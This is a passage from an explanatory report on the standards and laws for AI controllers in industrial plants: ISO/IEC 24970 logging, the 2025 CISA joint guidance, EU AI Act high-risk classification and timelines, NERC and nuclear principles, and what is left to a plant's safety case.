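ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logs, is nearly finished. A draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had just reached the final draft stage.

A European companion standard, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. In Britain, BSI published *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) as a draft on 28 May. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one relates it to the EU's AI Act.

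According to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. A shared information model would help a utility whose suppliers each log in their own format. But the standard covers AI systems in general, and CISA and its partners noted in December 2025 that international AI standards were mostly written with office computing in mind. A gateway or a PLC may not count as part of the AI system, so utilities should use their own contracts and designs to specify what these devices must log.

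## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws and official guidance mostly call for human oversight, a way to return to conventional control, and record-keeping. They rarely specify where in the command path a safety check must go, so a plant's owner must choose and justify its position. The most detailed official advice on AI in plants is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it may not cover a controller whose only purpose is to save energy.

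### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published the guidance on AI in operational technology that earlier sections draw on. The nine agencies come from seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The disclaimer states that the guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements.

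The agencies advise owners to limit, but do not forbid, active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine, summarises the advice in a press release as putting a person into "critical decisions" (NSA, 2025). For the tank, that could mean a person approves raising the usual water level and supervises the inflow every five minutes. Some programs change the control logic itself, not only the setpoints. For these, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state at which a person can step in.

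CISA and its partners give firmer advice on fallback. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and they advise owners to set thresholds for this switch that cover poor performance as well as danger. A performance threshold might have caught the low supply temperature at the German research factory. Staff are also advised to update their safety and emergency procedures with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

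The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. Rosenthal's distillation column is consistent with this guidance because the gate, not the language model, makes the safety decision.

Much of the remaining advice concerns suppliers. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains and where the models run. Suppliers should also report any sign that the AI can take inappropriate action, and the plant's operator should be able to switch AI features off. These terms matter most when the learned controller is part of a product that the plant bought for another reason.

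### How a setpoint can get back in

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and gives it no permanent inbound access. This suits programs that only advise, and the agencies' monitoring example is a maintenance program with read-only access. But a learned controller has to send its setpoints to the PLC, which can be arranged in at least three ways.

| Design | What enters the plant's network | What an intruder at the supplier could do |
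|---|---|---|
| The controller runs on site, and the supplier receives only data | New versions of the model, as files that staff test first | Hide a fault in an update |
| The controller runs in the cloud, and a gateway at the plant fetches each setpoint | One command every five minutes | Send any setpoint that the PLC accepts |
| The controller runs in the cloud, and an operator types in each setpoint | Nothing over the network | Mislead the operator |

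Running the controller on site fits the advice best. The agencies recommend asking suppliers whether their products can work on the premises or without a continuous link to the cloud. But a program that retrains every day, as the one in the Trane buildings did, would need enough computing power on site, or staff would have to test a new file daily.

With a gateway, the plant opens every connection itself, so its firewall can refuse all incoming ones. This meets the wording about inbound access but only part of its purpose, because the supplier's reply still moves the pump. The gateway should therefore accept only commands in the expected format, and the PLC should check them as it would any command from an untrusted sender. An intruder could then do little more at a single tank than a faulty controller could, but could still send harmful commands to all of a utility's tanks at once. Independent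 equipment faults are very unlikely to affect every tank at the same time.

Typing in the setpoints keeps the network path strictly one-way, but it would take 288 entries a day for the tank and 3,456 for the 12 values at one of the Trane cooling plants.

### Is an optimiser a "safety component"?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies its strictest duties for permitted uses to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III, as reproduced by SpringLex, includes systems "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not on this list. The AI in a European counterpart of the Yokkaichi plant would be high-risk only under another provision, for example if it were a safety component of certain pressure equipment.

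How the tank's controller is classified therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the second test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

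Two new paragraphs in Article 6 deal with optimisers. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Paragraph 1b reverses this exclusion if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to apply the high-risk classification. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft adds the condition that the system's owner must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another. An owner does not have to tell suppliers about its designation, but it can demand compliance with the high-risk rules when it buys the system.

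Suppose a designated waterworks uses the tank's learned controller to reduce pumping costs. The supplier could argue that the controller only optimises pumping and that the independent trip handles safety. Some examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support this view. The Commission would exclude a program that optimises the electricity grid by forecasting demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It would also exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

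Neither of those programs moves any equipment, though. In the Commission's examples for road traffic, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flow is not, partly because it doesn't directly trigger changes. A controller that sets a pump's inflow every five minutes has more in common with the system that adjusts traffic lights.

The trip also protects against only one kind of failure. It does not prevent the tank from running dry if the learned controller keeps the pump off, and firefighters may need that water. To show that a failure of the controller endangers nobody, the owner would also need protection against a low level, such as a rule in the PLC that switches to the fallback when the level falls to 2 m.

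Paragraph 1b does not specify whether to assess a failure with the other layers of protection working or without them. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the tank would overflow once in 10 years without the trip and once in 2,000 years with it. If the assessment excludes the other layers, almost any controller of a large pump or valve is a safety component. If it includes them, an optimiser with independent protection against both overflow and shortage is probably outside the high-risk category. The Commission's examples suggest including them, but are too weak to support a firm conclusion.

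One reason is that the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. A program that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The Commission also notes that a bridge could operate without its heavy-load detector and a road network without its traffic analyser. It treats the detector as an additional safety component, but uses the point about the road network as a reason to exclude the analyser.

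The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft dates from May, before Parliament and Council signed the amended definition, so the final version may differ.

A learned safety check is easier to classify than the controller it checks. If the waterworks installs a neural network to block commands that would flood the tank, the network's purpose is to prevent harm, so it is a safety component even if the controller is not. A fixed limit that an engineer writes into the PLC can do the same job without being an AI system. The Act therefore gives owners a legal reason, in addition to the technical ones, to keep learned components out of safety functions.

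An owner can also change an optimiser's classification by relying on it for safety. Under Article 25, a waterworks that gives a purchased program a new, high-risk purpose becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must normally hand over technical documents and explain known failures. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, however, the supplier has neither duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the program into a high-risk system. Owners therefore have reason to check for such a clause before they count a learned controller among their protections.

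### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the supplier, and the deployer, here the waterworks. The July 2026 amendments did not change the articles on logging, oversight and log retention.

| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 12: Logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | Which values to record, and whether the gateway and the PLC must keep records too |
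| 14: Oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely | Whether anyone approves individual commands, and which state is safe |
| 19: Provider's logs | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | How long to keep records from other equipment |
| 26: Deployer's duties | The deployer assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | How many plants one person may oversee |

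Article 14 calls for oversight that people can carry out effectively, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but it does not require operator approval. For the tank at 4.8 m, a stop button alone would hardly meet that standard, because the water can pass the operating limit before an operator reacts. The button must also stop the system in a safe state, which for the tank normally means switching to the fallback.

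Article 14 also expects the people in charge to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it.

A high-risk controller's log could be complete under Article 12 and still lack the information needed to explain an accident. In the earlier incident with the faulty gateway, the error appeared only in the PLC's register. Whether the PLC is part of the "AI system" depends on where the provider draws the system's boundary.

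Six months is also short for checking the assumptions behind a safety system. Suppose the tank's safety calculation assumes one dangerous demand a year. If such demands occur at random, a six-month log has about a 61 percent chance of containing none, so an auditor could learn little from it about whether the learned controller had changed the rate. Decision logs are small enough to store for longer.

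Articles 9 and 15 deal more directly with engineering. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, before they rely on warnings and training. Article 15 requires robustness and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. An assessor could use both to argue for a limit in the PLC, which is cheap and effective, but neither article mentions local controllers, independent sensors or the order of checks along a command path.

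### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Under Article 113, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's notice, reports that the amendments were published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the regulation as in force.

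A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those at some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

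Neither Article 111 nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining, so it is unclear how the exemption applies to a controller that keeps learning. The Trane program, for example, replaced its neural networks every day but kept the same inputs, outputs and training method. A supplier could argue that the design had not changed, though a regulator might reply that the rule for choosing commands had. An owner who wants a clear answer could freeze the model before December 2027, but would lose any benefit of further retraining.

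### Power grids and nuclear plants

Grid and nuclear regulators had strict rules for control systems before learned controllers came into use. The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require certified operators in the control rooms that run the main grid. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover programmable equipment whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A learned controller that sent setpoints to a large power station every five minutes would probably meet that test, but a program that planned next month's maintenance would not.

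The 15-minute test is based on how soon harm could follow, so it resembles the timing calculations for the tank more closely than the AI Act's purpose test does. But it only determines which equipment needs security measures, not whether a limit on a generator's output belongs in the control centre or beside the generator.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They base the care an AI system needs on the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. By that measure, a program that moves a valve in a cooling circuit needs far more scrutiny than one that sorts maintenance reports. The principles are not regulations, and an operator still has to satisfy its national regulator under the existing rules.

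### What is left to the safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear operators must have one by law, and owners in other industries often prepare something similar. Owners and operators justify most of their engineering decisions about a learned controller in this document, because the rules don't prescribe them.

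| Rule | Is it binding? | Where must the check sit? | What does it require of people and records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, 2025 | No | Not specified, though a fallback should exist | A person in critical decisions; logs that identify the AI |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Not specified | Effective oversight; automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
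| NERC standards | Yes, for the main grid in the United States and much of Canada | Not specified | Certified operators; security logs |
| Nuclear regulators' principles, 2024 | No | Not specified; more care where failure is serious and autonomy high | Human roles that suit the system's autonomy |
| IEC 61511 | Through contracts, or where regulators treat it as good practice | Outside the ordinary control system, if the owner claims a risk reduction of more than 10 | Regular tests and maintenance of safety functions |

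Only IEC 61511, which was not written for AI, influences where the safety check goes. It does so indirectly, by capping how much risk reduction can be credited to the control system.

Two waterworks could therefore give their operators the same stop button and keep the same logs, yet have very different protection. If the first checks commands only at the sender, it would miss the scale-factor error described earlier, which turned a command to lower the water into one that raised it. The tank could then overflow in less than eight minutes from a level of 4.0 m. If the second has a limit in the PLC and an independent trip, the PLC would stop the pump at 4.89 m, and the trip would still be available as a backup.

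For the second design, the safety case would have to explain why the PLC stops the pump at 4.89 m, how old a level reading may be, and what happens when commands stop arriving. It would state how many dangerous demands the owner expects each year and how many would require staff to return to the fallback. It would also name the people who may change these numbers and address water shortages, which the overflow trip cannot prevent.
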